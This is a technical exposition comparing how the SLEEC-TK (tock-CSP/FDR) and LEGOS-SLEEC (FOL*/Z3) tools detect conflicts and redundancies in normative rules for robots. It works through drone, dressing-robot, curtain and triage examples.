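A trace like this is called a counterexample because it shows that the rules are not conflict free. FDR finds it by exploring every state that the two processes can reach together. It checks for deadlock and timed deadlock separately, since a pair can pass the first check and fail the second. People without technical training find the traces hard to interpret, according to *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025).

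Rule authors do not have to write any CSP. Getir Yaman and colleagues describe how SLEEC-TK generates the processes and the list of checks when a rule file is saved, and a button starts FDR. In their example of an assistive-care robot, only two rules overlapped enough to need checking, and those two failed the deadlock check.

### The low battery and the alarm

The drone provides a conflict that is harder to see, because different events trigger the two rules:

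- RuleA: `when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25 then GoHome within 1 minutes`
- Rule3: `when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes`

RuleA sends the drone home to save its battery if there is no sign of a fire. It shares only the event `GoHome` with Rule3. FDR's counterexample runs as follows:

| Second | What happens | RuleA | Rule3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `BatteryCritical`, at 20 degrees | requires `GoHome` by second 60 | waits for an alarm |
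| 13 | `SoundAlarm` | still requires `GoHome` by second 60 | forbids `GoHome` until second 313 |
| 60 | nothing can happen | accepts `GoHome` but no further tock | accepts a tock but not `GoHome` |

The drone gets stuck if the alarm sounds at any time in that minute before the drone has left for home, not just at second 13. It also gets stuck if the alarm sounds first and the battery becomes critical less than four minutes later, because the whole minute allowed for going home then falls inside the ban.

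The drone could have avoided this conflict by leaving in the first 13 seconds or by choosing not to sound the alarm. The definition still counts it as a conflict because the rules allow the drone to wait and then sound the alarm. The SLEEC language does not record which events the drone controls, so the check treats an alarm that the drone chooses to sound like a smoke alarm that a robot cannot prevent. A reported conflict may therefore be unavoidable, or it may be one that a robot could avoid by planning a little ahead.

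The exact end of a ban also matters. In tock-CSP, a 240-second ban ends with the 240th tock, and the forbidden event can happen immediately afterwards. If ALMI's smoke alarm sounds exactly two minutes after the user falls and refuses help, the York definitions let the robot call at second 240, when the four-minute ban has just ended and the deadline has not quite passed. This case is a conflict under the definitions of Feng and colleagues. The two approaches agree if the alarm sounds a second earlier.

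### When each rule blocks the other's response

RuleC and RuleD are another pair of rules for the drone. Both apply when the battery becomes critical, and both require `CameraStart` by default. Their defeaters have opposite responses:

| Person nearby? | Above 35 degrees? | RuleC requires | RuleD requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | `CameraStart` | `CameraStart` |
| yes | no | `GoHome` | `SoundAlarm` |
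| yes or no | yes | `SoundAlarm` | `GoHome` |

In FDR's counterexample, the battery becomes critical at 33 degrees with a person nearby. RuleC's process now accepts only `GoHome`, and RuleD's accepts only `SoundAlarm`. Both events appear in both rules, so each can occur only if both processes accept it. RuleC therefore blocks the alarm, and RuleD blocks the flight home. Neither response has a deadline, so tocks can continue forever in a timed deadlock. If both responses had a one-minute limit, the pair would reach an ordinary deadlock at second 60.

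But neither rule contains the word "not". Someone reading them in English would probably conclude that the drone can sound its alarm and then fly home. Feng and colleagues' definitions, which test traces directly, support that reading. Suppose both responses have a limit of one minute, and consider this trace:

| Second | Event | Person nearby? | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `BatteryCritical` | yes | 33 |
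| 10 | `SoundAlarm` | yes | 33 |
| 20 | `GoHome` | yes | 33 |

The drone has done what RuleC and RuleD require, both in time. Neither rule forbids the other's response, so the trace obeys both. Whether the rules conflict in this situation therefore depends on the semantics, and the English text does not settle it.

The York reading has some merit. An author who writes "sound the alarm unless a person is nearby, in which case go home" may well want to spare that person the noise, and a drone that goes home and also sounds the alarm would defeat that purpose. But under the York definitions, RuleC blocks the alarm only until `GoHome` happens. The rule then starts again, and the drone can sound its alarm immediately.

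The same feature creates conflicts between rules that do not seem to disagree. Rule2 and Rule3 from the drone's sample rules are an example. Suppose the alarm sounds at second 0, so Rule3 forbids `GoHome` for five minutes. At second 10 the operator starts the camera near a person, and Rule2 requires an alarm by second 12. The English version of Rule3 does not forbid a second alarm, but under the published definitions its process accepts only tocks until second 300. Because the two rules share `SoundAlarm`, the second alarm cannot happen, and the pair deadlocks at second 12.

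The definitions can also miss a conflict that an earlier version of the tool reported. In the 2023 drone rules, one rule requires an alarm if the battery is critical and either a person is nearby or the temperature is above 35 degrees. Another requires an alarm when the battery is critical, unless a person is nearby, in which case the drone must fly home instead. SLEECVAL reported a conflict, and Getir Yaman and colleagues explained that the second rule's defeater prohibits the alarm when a person is present.

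Under the 2025 definitions, this pair should pass. The event for flying home appears in only one of the two rules, so the other rule cannot block it. Once the drone starts flying home, the second rule starts again and allows the alarm, which satisfies the first rule. RuleC and RuleD fail only because each mentions both events.

Writing down every intended prohibition is safer. If the drone must stay quiet near people, a separate rule can forbid `SoundAlarm` for five minutes when the battery becomes critical and a person is nearby. If RuleD then required its alarm within one minute, the two rules would conflict under both the York and Toronto definitions.

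### Why the tools check pairs

Checking rules in pairs keeps each search small, because a model of two rules has far fewer states than a model of twenty and doesn't grow when someone adds another rule to the set. The number of pairs does grow, to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* rules, but many pairs share no events, and separate computers can check the others at the same time. In 2023 the York group expected rule sets to contain between several tens and a few hundred rules, and by 2025 it expected tens.

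Pairs of rules are also easier to discuss. The experts who tried the tool told Getir Yaman and colleagues that working through all the problems in a large rule set at once could be overwhelming. With a pair, the lawyer who wrote one rule and the engineer who wrote the other can decide together which should change.

The disadvantage is that the check ignores all the other rules. Suppose the drone has a third rule, `when BatteryCritical then SoundAlarm within 10 seconds`. This is plausible, since Getir Yaman and colleagues assume that the drone's alarm sounds when its battery is low. RuleA gives the drone a minute to go home, but the new rule requires an alarm within 10 seconds, and Rule3 forbids going home for five minutes after an alarm. To obey all three rules, the drone has to leave before it sounds the alarm, so it has at most 10 seconds to leave.

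The tool would report the same conflict between RuleA and Rule3 as before. The report would not show that this conflict, which once depended on an unlucky alarm, now threatens the drone nearly every time its battery runs low in cool weather.

### The range of a measure

FDR can explore only a finite number of states, so every numeric measure needs a finite range of whole numbers. Getir Yaman and colleagues give 0 to 35 as an example. That range would be a poor choice for the drone's temperature. Several of the drone's rules have a defeater for temperatures above 35, and FDR would never test what happens when that defeater applies.

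Two invented rules show how this could mislead the people who write them. One requires the drone to go home within a minute when the battery becomes critical. The other requires the same at temperatures up to 35 degrees, but above that it forbids the drone to go home for five minutes, so that the drone keeps fighting the fire. If the battery becomes critical at 40 degrees, the first rule requires `GoHome` by second 60 and the second forbids it until second 300, so the pair deadlocks at second 60. The tool reports no conflict because FDR did not check this case.

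SLEEC-TK sets a default range for numeric measures in a separate file that users can edit. The range should include values on both sides of every threshold in the rules, but it can be small. If the rules compare the temperature only with 25 and 35, the values 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 cover every case, including the thresholds themselves. A tool could work out such values from the rules so that users would not have to.

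### Whether a measure can change

It is less clear whether a measure can change its value during a check. In the 2025 definitions, the process that supplies the measures accepts any value the first time a rule reads a measure, then gives that same value whenever either rule reads it again. For example, if the temperature is 20 when the battery becomes critical, it stays at 20 for the rest of the trace.

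Later in the same article, Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that longer deadlines make the checks slower because the values of the measures can change in each time unit, so every extra tock multiplies the number of possible states. This does not match the definition, and they do not explain the difference.

The difference could hide a conflict. For example, RuleA can conflict with an invented rule that stops the drone from abandoning a fire it has begun to film: `when CameraStart and temperature > 35 then not GoHome within 5 minutes`. The battery becomes critical at second 0, when the temperature is 20, so RuleA requires the drone to go home by second 60. A fire then breaks out, and the operator starts the camera at second 30, when the temperature is 40. The new rule now forbids the drone to go home until second 330, so at second 60 it cannot obey both rules.

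If the temperature cannot change, FDR will never find this trace. RuleA takes effect only when the temperature is below 25 and the new rule only when it is above 35, so no single temperature brings both into force. FDR would report no conflict, even though a growing fire could easily bring the two rules into conflict.

A better model would keep each measure constant within a second, so that both rules read the same value, and let it change at the next tock. The remark about running times suggests that the tool may already do this. Users can find out by giving it these two rules with a temperature range that extends above 35. It will report a conflict if measures can change during a check and none if they are fixed.

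## Conflicts that depend on the situation or on the whole rule set

A rule set can contain a conflict even if a robot can obey any two of its rules together. Here is a constructed example, with three rules for a robot that patrols a building:

- **S1:** `when SmokeDetected then SoundAlarm within 5 seconds otherwise CallOperator within 5 seconds`
- **S2:** `when SmokeDetected then not SoundAlarm within 20 seconds`
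- **S3:** `when SmokeDetected then not CallOperator within 20 seconds`

The author of S2 might be worried about panic, and the author of S3 might want the robot to rule out burnt toast before it disturbs the operator. After smoke at second 0, the robot has these options:

| Rules in force | What the robot can do |
|---|---|
| S1 and S2 | stay silent, then call the operator between seconds 5 and 10 |
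| S1 and S3 | sound the alarm by second 5 |
| S2 and S3 | do neither for 20 seconds |
| S1, S2 and S3 | nothing works |

These answers follow the Toronto definitions, which test whole traces. The York check would report a conflict between S1 and S3, because those rules allow the robot to stay silent for five seconds, and then S1 requires a call that S3 forbids. The report would not mention S2, which forbids the robot's alarm, so the conflict would look harmless, as if the robot only had to sound the alarm in time.

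### Rules that can never apply

In the paper that introduced LEGOS-SLEEC, Feng and colleagues define two kinds of conflict, both relative to the whole rule set. A rule has a **vacuous conflict** if no trace that obeys every rule in the set triggers it. All three smoke rules have this conflict. The set still looks consistent because a trace with no smoke obeys every rule, so a useful check must require the trigger to occur.

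The same clash can be vacuous for one rule and not for another. Take two of Feng and colleagues' curtain rules:

- `when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes`
- `when OpenCurtainRequest then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes`

Whenever the first rule applies, the second applies too, and its ban on the opening lasts longer than the first rule allows. The first rule therefore has a vacuous conflict, but the second does not, because the robot can obey it without trouble when the user is underdressed.

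A vacuous conflict can also arise through a chain of events. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give this example:

- **R1:** after event A, event B must follow within 5 hours.
- **R2:** after B, event C must follow within 5 hours.
- **R3:** after A, C must not happen for 10 hours.

If A happens at hour 0, B must follow by hour 5 and C by hour 10 at the latest, but R3 forbids C up to and including hour 10. R1 and R3 can therefore never apply, but R2 can, because B may happen without A. R2 and R3 can conflict even without R1 if B happens soon after A, and R1 makes that conflict unavoidable. If the ban lasted only nine hours, the robot could avoid the conflict by waiting until hour 5 to do B, then doing C after hour 9 and by hour 10.

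The vacuity check can miss a bad combination of rules, because a rule set passes if even one trace satisfies it. The drone's three low-battery rules pass, for example, although the drone can obey them all only by leaving before it sounds the alarm.

The definition also covers a fault within a single rule. If a rule's trigger contains an impossible condition, such as a temperature both below 25 and above 35, no trace triggers the rule, so it formally has a vacuous conflict. Reporting this fault would be useful, although "conflict" is a misleading name for it.

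### Conflicts that need a particular history

ALMI's smoke and fall rules do not have vacuous conflicts. The robot can deal with a fire, and it can deal with a user who falls and refuses help. It gets into trouble only when both happen within a short time. Feng and colleagues call this a **situational conflict**, and their definition has three parts:

1. A *situation* for a rule is a complete record of events and measures up to the moment that triggers the rule. It may also fix some later values of the measures, but no later events.
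2. The situation is *feasible* if it has not yet broken any rule.
3. The rule has a situational conflict if, for some feasible situation, every continuation with those measure values breaks some rule in the set.

The later measure values are included because a fallback may depend on them. For example, the dressing robot may have to check whether the user assents to a support call two minutes after the trigger.

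Feng and colleagues illustrate the definition with two more curtain rules:

- `when SupportCalled then OpenCurtain within 40 minutes`
- `when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes`

(The second is their ordinary curtain rule with a "not" added, which makes it perverse but convenient.) The robot calls support at minute 1, so it must open the curtains by minute 41. It has not done so when a dressed user asks for open curtains, which starts the ban:

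| Time of the request | The ban covers | Time left for opening the curtains |
|---|---|---|
| minute 10 | minutes 10 to 40 | minute 41 |
| minute 11 | minutes 11 to 41 | none |

A request at minute *m* starts a ban that lasts until *m* + 30. The robot has no free moment if *m* + 30 ≥ 41, so any request from minute 11 to minute 41 causes a conflict. A request at minute 11 starts a ban that ends exactly at minute 41, and as with ALMI, this counts as a conflict only because the Toronto definitions include the end point of each time limit.

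If the robot had opened the curtains at minute 5, there would have been no conflict. The history in which it waited still meets the definition, because waiting had not broken a rule. A situational conflict therefore shows only that the robot could not obey every rule once the last trigger had occurred. It may have been able to avoid the conflict earlier.

A rule has a vacuous conflict exactly when every feasible situation that triggers it leads to a breach, whereas a situational conflict requires only one such situation. The 2024 paper with the A, B and C rules recommends repairing vacuous conflicts first because, until the repair, any situation that triggers the faulty rule also shows up as a situational conflict.

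Taken literally, the definition can attribute a conflict to the wrong rule. Suppose ALMI's user falls and refuses help at minute 0, the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1, and a meal is due at minute 2. The robot has broken no rule yet, but it can no longer avoid breaking one. The meal rule therefore has a situational conflict, although it has nothing to do with emergency calls. Silva Junior and colleagues give a narrower definition, which requires the rule's own response to conflict with another rule's. This is closer to what LEGOS-SLEEC checks for in practice.

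The definition also relies on other people cooperating. For example, one rule might be `when FallDetected then UserAnswers within 1 minutes otherwise CallSupport within 1 minutes`, and another might forbid a support call for ten minutes after a fall. Both rules can be satisfied if the user answers, so the fall does not count as a conflict, even though the user may be unconscious. The York check would report this pair because it searches for any permitted path to a dead end. LEGOS-SLEEC would find the problem only through an odd situation in which the robot detects a second fall after the first has gone unanswered for a minute.

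### Writing a trace as a collection of records

Feng and colleagues' N-Check method, implemented in the tool LEGOS-SLEEC, checks each rule in turn with the entire rule set in force. Calinescu and colleagues consider it complementary to the York group's pairwise checks.

To answer such questions, the tool translates the rules into first-order logic with relational objects, or FOL\*. In ordinary first-order logic, "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃) apply to the members of a domain, which is infinite if it includes all moments in time. FOL\* applies them only to records called relational objects, and any solution contains only finitely many of these records. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2022) developed the logic in *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* to test whether a system's requirements comply with laws such as Ontario's health-privacy act.

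Each record belongs to a class and has attributes, which are whole numbers or true-or-false values. A special attribute states whether the record exists in the solution at all. Formulas can compare attributes, add them and multiply them by constants. For SLEEC rules, every kind of event has its own class, and one further class holds the values of all the measures at a given time. The curtain trace with the request at minute 11 becomes four records:

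| Class | Time | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| SupportCalled | 1 | none |
| Measures | 1 | underDressed = false |
| OpenCurtainRequest | 11 | none |
| Measures | 11 | underDressed = false |

Nothing happens between minutes 1 and 11, so that period needs no records. A thirty-year trace would need no more records than a thirty-minute one if both had the same number of events. In the York model, by contrast, every second is an event.

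Now take the rule that the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes when a dressed user asks. In FOL\* it reads, with shorter names than Feng and colleagues use:

∀ *r* : Request. (∃ *m* : Measures. *m*.time = *r*.time ∧ ¬*m*.underDressed) ⇒ (∃ *c* : Opening. *r*.time ≤ *c*.time ≤ *r*.time + 30)

The formula means that, for every request, if a measure record with the same time shows that the user is not underdressed, then the curtains are opened at the time of the request or within 30 minutes after it. (The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "if … then".) The translation adds an axiom that two measure records with the same time must be identical, so that all the rules use the same values, as they do in the York model. The general form of the translation also requires a measure record for every trigger event, so a solution cannot satisfy a rule just by omitting the record.

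### From a vacuous conflict to an unsatisfiable formula

To check a rule for a vacuous conflict, LEGOS-SLEEC combines the translations of all the rules with a statement that the rule's trigger occurs. For the two curtain rules with limits of 30 and 40 minutes, the combined formula has these parts:

- the 30-minute rule, as above
- the 40-minute ban: ∀ *r* : Request. ¬∃ *c* : Opening. *r*.time ≤ *c*.time ≤ *r*.time + 40
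- the trigger: ∃ *r* : Request. ∃ *m* : Measures. *m*.time = *r*.time ∧ ¬*m*.underDressed
- the axiom about measure records

The third part requires any solution to contain a request from a dressed user at some time *t*. The first part then requires an opening between *t* and *t* + 30, while the second forbids any opening between *t* and *t* + 40. These requirements contradict each other for every *t*, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the 30-minute rule has a vacuous conflict. Feng and colleagues prove that the formula for a rule is unsatisfiable if and only if that rule has a vacuous conflict under their definition.

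If the ban lasted 20 minutes, the formula would have a solution, such as a request at minute 0 and an opening at minute 25. An empty collection of records would satisfy the formula if it left out the trigger.

For smoke at time *t*, smoke rule S1 requires an alarm between *t* and *t* + 5 or, as a fallback if no alarm happens, a call between *t* + 5 and *t* + 10. S2 rules out the alarm and S3 rules out the call, so the combined formula is contradictory only when it includes all three rules.

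### How LEGOS looks for a solution

LEGOS, the satisfiability checker inside LEGOS-SLEEC, cannot try every collection of records, because a collection can be any size. It starts with an empty collection and no rules, and adds records and rules as needed. It uses Z3 for the basic reasoning, a widely used solver for whole-number formulas that contain no "for every" or "there is".

To remove those two phrases, LEGOS replaces "there is" with a new record and "for every" with one copy of the statement for each record already in the collection. It then puts two questions to Z3:

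- In the *loose* question, new records may appear freely, and the "for every" statements do not yet apply to them. If even this has no solution, the original formula has none.
- In the *strict* question, every new record must be identical to one already in the collection. A solution to this question satisfies all the rules that LEGOS has used so far.

If the strict question has a solution, LEGOS tests it against the remaining rules. It returns the solution if it obeys them all, and otherwise adds a rule that the solution breaks. If only the loose question has a solution, the collection is too small, and LEGOS adds records. A run on the two curtain rules would go roughly like this:

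| Round | Records at the start | Rules in use | What LEGOS does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | adds a request and a measure record, because the trigger needs them |
| 2 | request, measures | none | finds that these break the 30-minute rule, and adds that rule |
| 3 | request, measures | 30-minute rule | adds an opening, because the rule needs one |
| 4 | request, measures, opening | 30-minute rule | finds that the opening breaks the ban, and adds the ban |
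| 5 | request, measures, opening | both | finds no solution even to the loose question, and stops |

Even if the rule set contained fifty other rules, this run would never have to use them, because the contradiction between two rules remains whatever else is in the set.

LEGOS does not always finish its search, because it was built for requirements in a temporal logic whose satisfiability problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every instance. The 2022 paper proves that LEGOS stops if the user limits the number of records. It may then return "bounded-UNSAT", which means that there is no solution within the limit but there may be a larger one.

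Three invented rules for a night-watch robot show what can go wrong without a limit:

- `when PatrolStart then PatrolEnd within 60 minutes`
- `when PatrolStart then not PatrolEnd within 10 minutes`
- `when PatrolEnd then PatrolStart within 60 minutes`

A robot could follow these rules for as long as it ran. Each patrol lasts more than ten minutes and at most an hour, and another begins within an hour of its end. But Feng and colleagues define a trace as a finite list, so every trace ends with a patrol that has not finished or a new one that has not begun. By their definition, all three rules therefore have vacuous conflicts. LEGOS would not report these conflicts, because each new patrol satisfies the loose question and requires more records. With a limit, it would return bounded-UNSAT, which does not prove a conflict.

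Anyone can verify a solution by testing the listed records against the rules. An unsatisfiable result means that no finite collection of records satisfies the rules, so verifying it requires a proof. Feng, Marsso and Chechik (2024), in *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects*, added a way for LEGOS to record its reasoning so that a separate program can check each step. The tool also uses these proofs to explain conflicts to the people who wrote the rules.

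### Finding a situation with no way out

A situational conflict is harder to express as a formula than vacuity. The vacuity check tests whether some trace obeys the rules and triggers a particular one, while the situational check tests whether there is a history after which every continuation breaks a rule. FOL\* can quantify over every record in a collection, but not over every possible collection, as "every continuation" requires.

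If someone already suspects that a situation causes a conflict, LEGOS-SLEEC can easily test it by adding the situation to the rules as a list of facts and checking whether any trace satisfies all the rules and facts. Finding a situation to test is more difficult.

Feng and colleagues take a shortcut that depends on the shape of SLEEC time limits. Each limit covers an unbroken stretch of time. If the robot must do something by a deadline, and a ban already in force lasts until that deadline or beyond, the robot has no free moment left. When several bans on the same event are in force, only the longest matters. The tool can therefore look for a bad combination of obligations at the moment of the trigger, without exploring what happens next. (An obligation here can be a requirement or a ban.) It uses three descriptions:

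- An obligation is **active** if it has come into force and the robot has neither fulfilled nor violated it yet.
- An active obligation is **forced** if the robot has no alternative to it, because there is no fallback or because the fallback is blocked.
- An active requirement is **blocked** if a forced ban on the same event lasts at least until the requirement's deadline. An active ban is blocked if a forced requirement for the same event falls due no later than the end of the ban.

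In the curtain example, both obligations are active at minute 11, and neither has a fallback, so both are forced. The requirement falls due at minute 41 and the ban ends at minute 41, so each blocks the other. If the request came at minute 10 instead, the ban would end at minute 40, and neither obligation would be blocked.

A response with a fallback is blocked only if every step is blocked at the time it would happen. In the smoke example, S2 blocks the alarm, which is due by second 5. The fallback, a call, would run from second 5 to second 10, but S3 bans calling until second 20, so the call is blocked too. Without S3, the alarm would still be blocked, but the robot could wait for the fallback, so S1's response as a whole would not be blocked and the alarm would not be forced.

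The definitions of "forced" and "blocked" depend on each other, so writing them all out in advance would make the formula grow exponentially with the number of obligations. The translation instead creates a record for each claim that an obligation is blocked. LEGOS applies the definition of "blocked" only to the records that turn up during its search, just as it adds other rules only when needed.

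For each rule, the tool now looks for a history that ends with the rule's trigger, has not broken any rule, and leaves the rule's response blocked. It no longer has to consider every continuation. If it finds such a history, it can show that situation to the rule's author. The meal rule in the ALMI example is not flagged, because nothing prevents the robot from telling the user about the meal.

Feng and colleagues prove that every solution is a real situational conflict under their definition. If some continuation obeyed all the rules even though a required response was blocked, the required event would have to happen by its deadline. But a forced ban covers all the time up to that deadline, so the event would break a rule for which the robot has no fallback. The argument for a blocked ban is the same, with the requirement and the ban swapped.

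This guarantee covers the rules as written, which may differ from what their writers intended. Silva Junior and colleagues applied LEGOS-SLEEC to rules for a body sensor network that monitors a patient's health. One rule requires the system to pursue outdoor tracking within 300 seconds of starting it. Another forbids the system from pursuing outdoor tracking once the patient's consent to partial tracking takes effect. The tool reported a situational conflict, and the researchers describe a patient who withdraws consent during monitoring.

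However, the second rule has no time limit, and the 2024 definitions treat a missing limit as zero, so the ban lasts for a single instant. The two rules conflict only if the new consent takes effect exactly 300 seconds after the start and the system has not yet pursued the tracking. If the consent took effect a second earlier, the system could obey the ban and still pursue the tracking a second later. The reported conflict is real, but the formal rule protects the patient far less than seems intended. If the ban lasted an hour, the rules would conflict whenever consent changed within those 300 seconds and the system had not yet pursued the tracking.

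### Conflicts that the shortcut misses

The guarantee does not work in the other direction. A situation can be hopeless even though no response is blocked when the trigger occurs, because the obligations that will clash are not yet all in force. Feng and colleagues call this a **transitive** situational conflict, and their method does not check for it.

The rules about A, B and C produce a conflict that depends on the situation if R3 is changed to forbid C only when A happens at night. R1 then no longer has a vacuous conflict, because the robot can obey all the rules if A happens by day. But if A happens at night, B has to follow within five hours and C within ten, and R3 forbids C throughout that time. The robot can't avoid breaking a rule once A has happened. The tool doesn't detect this at that moment, because no rule forbids B and no rule requires C yet.

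In the original version, the vacuity check would have detected the problem because it covers complete traces and follows chains of any length. The gap therefore concerns chains that cause a conflict in some situations but not all.

The example in Feng and colleagues' appendix is subtler. With invented names for its four events, the rules are:

- **T1:** `when AirRequested then OpenWindow within 5 minutes`
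- **T2:** `when SprayDisinfectant then not OpenWindow within 4 minutes`
- **T3:** `when SpillDetected then SprayDisinfectant within 3 minutes`
- **T4:** `when AirRequested then not SprayDisinfectant within 1 minutes`

Suppose the robot sprays at minute 0. At minute 1 it detects a new spill, and the user asks for fresh air:

| Rule | What it requires or forbids | When |
|---|---|---|
| T2 (first spray) | no open window | minutes 0 to 4 |
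| T1 | open the window | by minute 6 |
| T4 | no spraying | minutes 1 to 2 |
| T3 | spray again | by minute 4 |

The robot has to spray again after minute 2 and no later than minute 4. If it sprays at minute 3, the window must stay closed until minute 7, and if it sprays at minute 4, until minute 8. Either way, the second ban begins before the first has left a gap, and it lasts beyond the deadline at minute 6. The robot can't open the window in time whatever it does. (In the published version, the first spray happens at the same moment as the request for air, which T4 forbids. Moving it one minute earlier repairs the example.)

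At minute 1, however, the only ban on opening the window ends two minutes before the deadline, and the ban on spraying ends two minutes before the spray is due, so neither requirement is blocked. To recognise the conflict, the tool would have to show that, for every permitted time of the second spray, the window stays closed too long. This is the "every continuation" problem again, which Feng and colleagues leave for future work.

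The tool can still detect part of the problem. When the robot sprays for the second time, T2's new ban clashes with the request for air, and the tool can report T2. Similarly, it can report R2 once B has happened at night. However, the author does not learn that the clash was already unavoidable. Someone who sees only that T1 and T2 conflict might reasonably decide that the robot should open the window before it sprays, but in the situation above, the first spray has already made that impossible.

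## Redundant rules

A rule is redundant if the robot would have to behave in the same way without it. Redundancy is a milder fault than conflict, because the robot can still obey every rule. But somebody has to maintain the extra rule, and its redundancy can be a sign that its author misunderstood another rule. York's definition compares two rules, while Toronto's compares one rule with all the others.

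### One rule inside another

Rule1 requires the drone to sound an alarm when its camera starts near a person, and Rule2 requires the drone to do so within 2 seconds. Under the York convention, Rule1 allows any delay, so a drone that obeys Rule2 also obeys Rule1.

Getir Yaman and colleagues define redundancy for two rules that share events and do not conflict. One rule is redundant with respect to another if it allows every course of events that the other allows, with the same timing and the same values for the other rule's measures. FDR tests this with a refinement check, which searches for a trace that one rule allows and the other does not:

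| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does Rule2 allow anything that Rule1 forbids? | No, so Rule1 is redundant. |
| Does Rule1 allow anything that Rule2 forbids? | Yes: the camera starts near a person, and three seconds pass without an alarm. |

If both answers were "no", the rules would be equivalent. The comparison has to include the tocks, because without them Rule1 and Rule2 allow the same sequences of events.

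A ban is redundant if a longer ban on the same action has the same trigger. For example, Rule3 forbids the drone from going home for five minutes after an alarm, so a rule forbidding it from going home for three minutes after the same alarm would add nothing.

Under the Toronto convention, Rule1 requires an immediate alarm, so Rule2 is the redundant one instead. A team that ran both tools on the same file and deleted every rule they reported would lose both alarm rules.

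York's published definition also has a gap, because it requires matching values only for the measures that the other rule mentions. Here are two invented rules for the drone:

- `when BatteryCritical then GoHome within 10 minutes`
- `when BatteryCritical and windSpeed > light then GoHome within 1 minutes`

The second rule adds something in strong wind, but the definition, taken literally, makes it redundant. The first rule does not mention wind, so if it allows a five-minute delay, the definition counts the same delay on a calm day as a match. The definition should require a match at every wind speed. Users of SLEEC-TK can check whether the tool has the same gap by entering these two rules.

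### Several rules that do the work of one

Feng and colleagues call a rule redundant if removing it from the rule set allows no new behaviour. (One sentence in their paper says the opposite because the word "not" is missing. Kolyakov and colleagues give the correct wording.) Their example has three curtain rules:

- **r5:** `when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes`
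- **r6:** `when OpenCurtainRequest then SignalOpenCurtain unless underDressed`
- **r7:** `when SignalOpenCurtain then OpenCurtain within 20 minutes`

Suppose a dressed user asks for open curtains at minute 0. Rule r6 has no time limit, so under the Toronto convention the robot must give the signal at once. Rule r7 then requires it to open the curtains by minute 20. Rule r5 requires only that they open by minute 30, so it is redundant in this case.

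If r7 allowed 40 minutes, r5 would no longer be redundant. The robot could open the curtains at minute 35, which would satisfy r6 and r7 but break r5. More generally, if r6 allowed *s* minutes for the signal and r7 allowed *t* minutes after it, r5 would be redundant exactly when *s* + *t* ≤ 30.

Checking the rules in pairs would not reveal this, because neither r6 nor r7 is enough to make r5 redundant:

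| Rule compared with r5 | A trace that obeys this rule but breaks r5 |
|---|---|
| r6 | A dressed user asks, the robot signals at once, and the curtains stay closed. |
| r7 | A dressed user asks, the robot never signals, and the curtains stay closed. |

Under the York convention, r5 would not be redundant even with both other rules in force. Because r6 has no time limit, the robot could delay the signal indefinitely, and only r5 would set a deadline for the curtains.

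A similar example comes from DAISY, a system that directs patients through triage in an emergency department. One rule requires it to examine the patient's state when it meets a user. A second requires it to form an intention to examine the patient when it meets a user, and a third requires it to examine the patient's state when it forms that intention. In their paper on large language models, Feng and colleagues show that the first rule is redundant. They number the rules 10, 10_01 and 10_02, which suggests that somebody split rule 10 into two steps and kept the original.

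If both methods gave the rules the same meaning, the Toronto definition of redundancy would cover every case that the York definition is meant to catch, although Calinescu and colleagues call the methods complementary. A rule that is unnecessary because of one other rule remains unnecessary however many more rules the set contains. A pairwise result has the advantage of depending on only two rules, so changes elsewhere in the set cannot affect it.

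### Checking for redundancy by assuming a breach

To test r5, LEGOS-SLEEC takes it out of the rule set and adds a statement that the robot breaks it. Feng and colleagues call this statement the rule's noncompliant fact:

`exists OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed while not (OpenCurtain within 30 minutes)`

In other words, at some point a dressed user asks for open curtains, and they do not open within 30 minutes. A trace satisfies this statement exactly when it breaks r5. The tool translates the statement and the remaining rules into FOL\*, the logic it also uses to find conflicts, and searches for a trace that satisfies them all:

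1. The breach requires a request from a dressed user at some time *t*, and no opening between *t* and *t* + 30.
2. Rule r6 requires a signal at *t*.
3. Rule r7 then requires an opening between *t* and *t* + 20.
4. The first step has ruled out that whole interval, so no such trace exists and r5 is redundant.

If r7 allowed 40 minutes, the search would find a trace, for example one with an opening at minute 35. Only r5 would forbid this trace, so it would show the rule's author what r5 contributes.

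A bounded-UNSAT result does not prove that the rule is redundant, because a trace with more records might still break it. Keeping the rule would be safer.

Both groups' definitions apply to whole rules, so they can miss a useless clause inside a rule that is otherwise needed. For example, the 60-second limit in the dressing robot's rule for cold rooms never applies if the rule's exceptions are in the wrong order. Removing the whole rule would still change what the robot may do, so the rule would not be redundant under either definition. Getir Yaman and colleagues mention that a separate check can find responses the robot can never reach.

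### Removing rules one at a time

If two authors write the same rule, each copy is redundant because the other imposes the same requirement. Deleting both would remove that requirement, so the team should delete one rule at a time and repeat the check before deleting another.

Rules that look different can also be redundant. DAISY's definitions include the events `MeetingUser` and `MeetingPatient`, which the tools treat as unrelated. Feng and colleagues used a large language model to suggest relations between such names and asked stakeholders to confirm them. The stakeholders agreed that these two events are the same, since DAISY's only users are patients. If one rule requires DAISY to examine the patient's state on `MeetingUser` and another requires it on `MeetingPatient`, each becomes redundant once the tool treats the events as the same. Adding such relations exposed further redundancies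 in the group's case studies.

A tool that compares rules in pairs may report many more redundancies than there are rules to delete. If four authors write the same rule, there are six redundant pairs, but deleting three of the rules resolves them all. Getir Yaman and colleagues likewise resolved several redundancies in the dressing robot's rules by removing a single rule.

### An exception that has no effect

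Sometimes deleting the redundant rule is the wrong repair. Feng and colleagues use these two rules to illustrate the language:

- `when MeetingUser then ExaminingPatient within 30 minutes unless patientStressed`
- `when MeetingPatient then ExaminingPatient within 30 minutes`

If the two triggers are the same event, the first rule is redundant, because the second already requires DAISY to examine every patient. Whoever wrote the first rule presumably added the exception to spare stressed patients, but it cancels only the duty in that rule. DAISY still has to examine them under the second.

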